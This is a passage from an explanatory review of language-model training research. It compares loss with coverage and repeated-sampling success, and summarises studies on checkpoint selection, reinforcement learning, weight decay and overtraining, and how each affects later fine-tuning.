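The proof relies on the fact that whenever a model fails to cover a training response, its log-probability for that response is at least log N below the true distribution's. A model with many such failures would fit the training data worse than the true distribution does, so it could not be the best fit. The proof only requires counting the failures, whereas estimating the divergence requires adding up their sizes, which can grow with response length.

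Response length still affects coverage somewhat. For a simple class of models with fixed features, Chen and colleagues prove that the divergence can be as large as H/(4n) for responses of H tokens, while their limit on coverage grows only with the logarithm of H. For richer classes, the limit depends on how much real choice there is along the response, and in the worst case it also grows with H. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which passes through the data once, can still produce coverage that worsens with length. Rescaling each gradient to a similar size removes the problem in their model. Chen and colleagues suspect that the Adam optimiser has a similar effect but have not proved it.

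### Path-finding experiments and the choice of a checkpoint

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed a graph's edges and asked for a path from a start to a target. Four paths were valid, but the training data showed only one of them. In 90% of prompts, a rule based on odd and even numbers determined which one, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. A model could in principle work out from the prompt which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard to learn during fine-tuning.

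As fine-tuning continued, the divergence fell steadily, but the coverage profile improved and then got worse. Coverage was best when the model handled both kinds of prompt equally well. After that, further training lowered the loss by making the model favour the common rule over the rare one.

In a simplified calculation, a model that gives each of two rules a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats and finds the right path within eight samples 99.6% of the time. A model that gives the rules 90% and 10% has a lower loss, 0.33 nats, but succeeds within eight samples 95.7% of the time. With a single sample, the first model succeeds 50% of the time and the second 82%, so the model with the lower loss is better with one sample but worse with eight. In the experiment, divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, and coverage predicted it better for large N.

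A second experiment used paths with 8, 16 or 24 layers of nodes between the start and the target. The final divergence grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile did not change. On 5% of prompts, the correct choice in half of the layers followed a rule that the model could not learn. If the model guesses in those layers, these prompts add 0.14 nats to the average loss with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24, but they are still only 5% of prompts. Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to produce these effects, so the results aren't evidence of how common the effects are in language.

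Coverage is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the true probability of a response. Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing among checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, by a tournament. The tournament compares each checkpoint with every other one and measures the share of held-out responses to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest of these shares, and the lowest score wins. In a tournament between models A and B with N = 16, A scores 0 and B scores 5%, so A wins even though their losses are equal.

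In the first path-finding experiment, the tournament chose a checkpoint that solved more prompts with repeated sampling than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence did. A second version of the tournament also samples responses from the candidates, so that a poor candidate cannot distort the scores. The published tests use only the path-finding task, so the method's value for large language models is still unknown.

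### How further training changes coverage

Reinforcement learning needs coverage but can reduce it. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yue and others that compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had a few attempts, but the base models solved more when each had tens to hundreds. This happened with six training algorithms and in several model families. The trained models gave less varied answers, but making their sampling more random only narrowed the gap.

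*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) finds that further training pushes success rates on individual tasks towards 0 or 1, which makes a model less like A and more like B. In the largest models tested, this lowered the share of tasks solved at least once in many samples. That share rose in the smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, because the training taught them basic skills such as writing valid commands to outside tools. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports the same polarisation late in the supervised training of robot controllers, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

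The effect also varies with the base model and the training data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the number of AIME 2025 competition problems that a Qwen model ever solved from 23 to 25 out of 30, but lowered the number for a Gemma model from 20 to 18. Of 377 programming problems, the Qwen model solved 238 before training, 240 after training on mathematics, and 228 after training on both mathematics and code. Differences of two problems may be chance, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.29%.

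*TailSFT* (2026) gives some evidence that protecting coverage is useful. Its method trains less on responses whose probability has already risen, which leaves more probability for the base model's other responses. In all 11 comparisons where ordinary fine-tuning had lost more coverage than it gained, the method maintained or improved success within 16 samples on problems the base model could sometimes solve. Models fine-tuned this way also did better after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

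### When a lower loss leads to worse fine-tuning

Coverage describes a model whose parameters stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes them, and models with similar losses can respond differently to it. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with different strengths of weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, then fine-tuned them on up to twelve tasks. Developers usually set the strength to 0.1. The table gives the best strength tested, judged by pre-training loss and by average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

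| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best strength for pre-training loss | Best strength after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the setting with the lowest loss did not give the best fine-tuned model. This is clearest in the last row. Strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pre-training losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064 nats, and before fine-tuning the models scored 61%, 60% and 56% on five general tests. The base models with lower loss therefore scored higher. After fine-tuning on reasoning, however, the two models with higher losses both did better than the model with the lowest loss.

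That group contains only four models, and the one with a weight decay strength of 0.1 came from an earlier project, so it may differ from the others in more than weight decay. The study also covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters and doesn't include reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues found that models trained with stronger weight decay overfit less, and that a simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from their internal representations. They say these are correlations and may not explain the benefit.

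Longer pre-training can cause a similar conflict. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, though, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It also scored about 2% lower on several general tests, roughly the level of a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

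This decline did not appear in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline begins. Each model's checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as training length.

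Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer, and beyond some point this damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning with one learning rate for all models had the same effect. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented the decline on some tasks but not on others.

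Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility largely to the falling learning rate, which leaves the model in a sharper region where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the rate constant after warm-up, although lowering it usually improves pre-training loss.

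Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned each of four one-billion-parameter models at different learning rates. When versions of the same model had equal loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained at higher rates did worse on six general tests. Equal loss therefore did not mean equal competence, even between versions with the same starting point and training data.

### What the loss still predicts

Loss remains a good guide within one pre-training recipe. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models that differed in size and length of pre-training after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with lower pre-training loss consistently got more first answers right. This relation became more regular with more reinforcement learning, and it was tighter than the one between pre-training loss and performance after fine-tuning alone. Han and colleagues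 also found that models with lower loss tended to perform better after fine-tuning.

These findings are compatible with the reversals. More parameters and data normally improve both the loss and the model's performance after further training, except perhaps when training is extremely long. Changing weight decay or the learning-rate schedule can improve one while worsening the other. Also, most of the evidence in favor of using the loss concerns first answers, on which model B beats model A.

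### Competence as what can be elicited

To describe models after further training, a skill framework would have to define competence as the chance that a skill can be elicited, instead of using the error rate on first answers. If each sampled answer to a text-piece is right with probability p, competence with N samples would be the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one right answer, over the text-pieces that need the skill. With N = 1, this is the ordinary success rate.

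Arora and Goyal's theorem holds for any error set, so it applies unchanged if the error set consists of the text-pieces on which N samples would probably all fail. Arora and Goyal count a loss of 1/2 or more as a mistake. If each prompt in the example is a text-piece that needs eight skills, model A makes a mistake on every text-piece, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its skills, while model B makes a mistake on a share θ = 5% of them. With 16 samples, θ falls to almost zero for model A but stays at 5% for model B, and the theorem still allows model B error rates of up to 16% on most skills.

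Average loss cannot distinguish the two models, so the step that infers mistakes from loss would need to be replaced. Cloze questions with four options would also be unsuitable, because sixteen random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. A test of elicitation therefore needs open-ended answers and a way to detect those that are right by luck.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a task is within a base model's reach before further training. Researchers measure the model's success rate per attempt and over many attempts, and check a sample of its successes for faulty reasoning. They also test each component skill separately and check whether the model can finish the task with help. The threshold for "within reach" depends on how many samples the later training will draw. The component-skill measure depends on the weakest skill, so it is sensitive to noise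 and to how finely the researchers divide the task.

Repeated sampling is only one way to elicit a skill, and models may rank differently under other methods. The OLMo-2 model trained with a weight decay of 0.1 did better on general tests before fine-tuning than the models it was compared with, but it was worse at reasoning after fine-tuning. Claims about elicited competence therefore need to specify the method and the amount of sampling or training.
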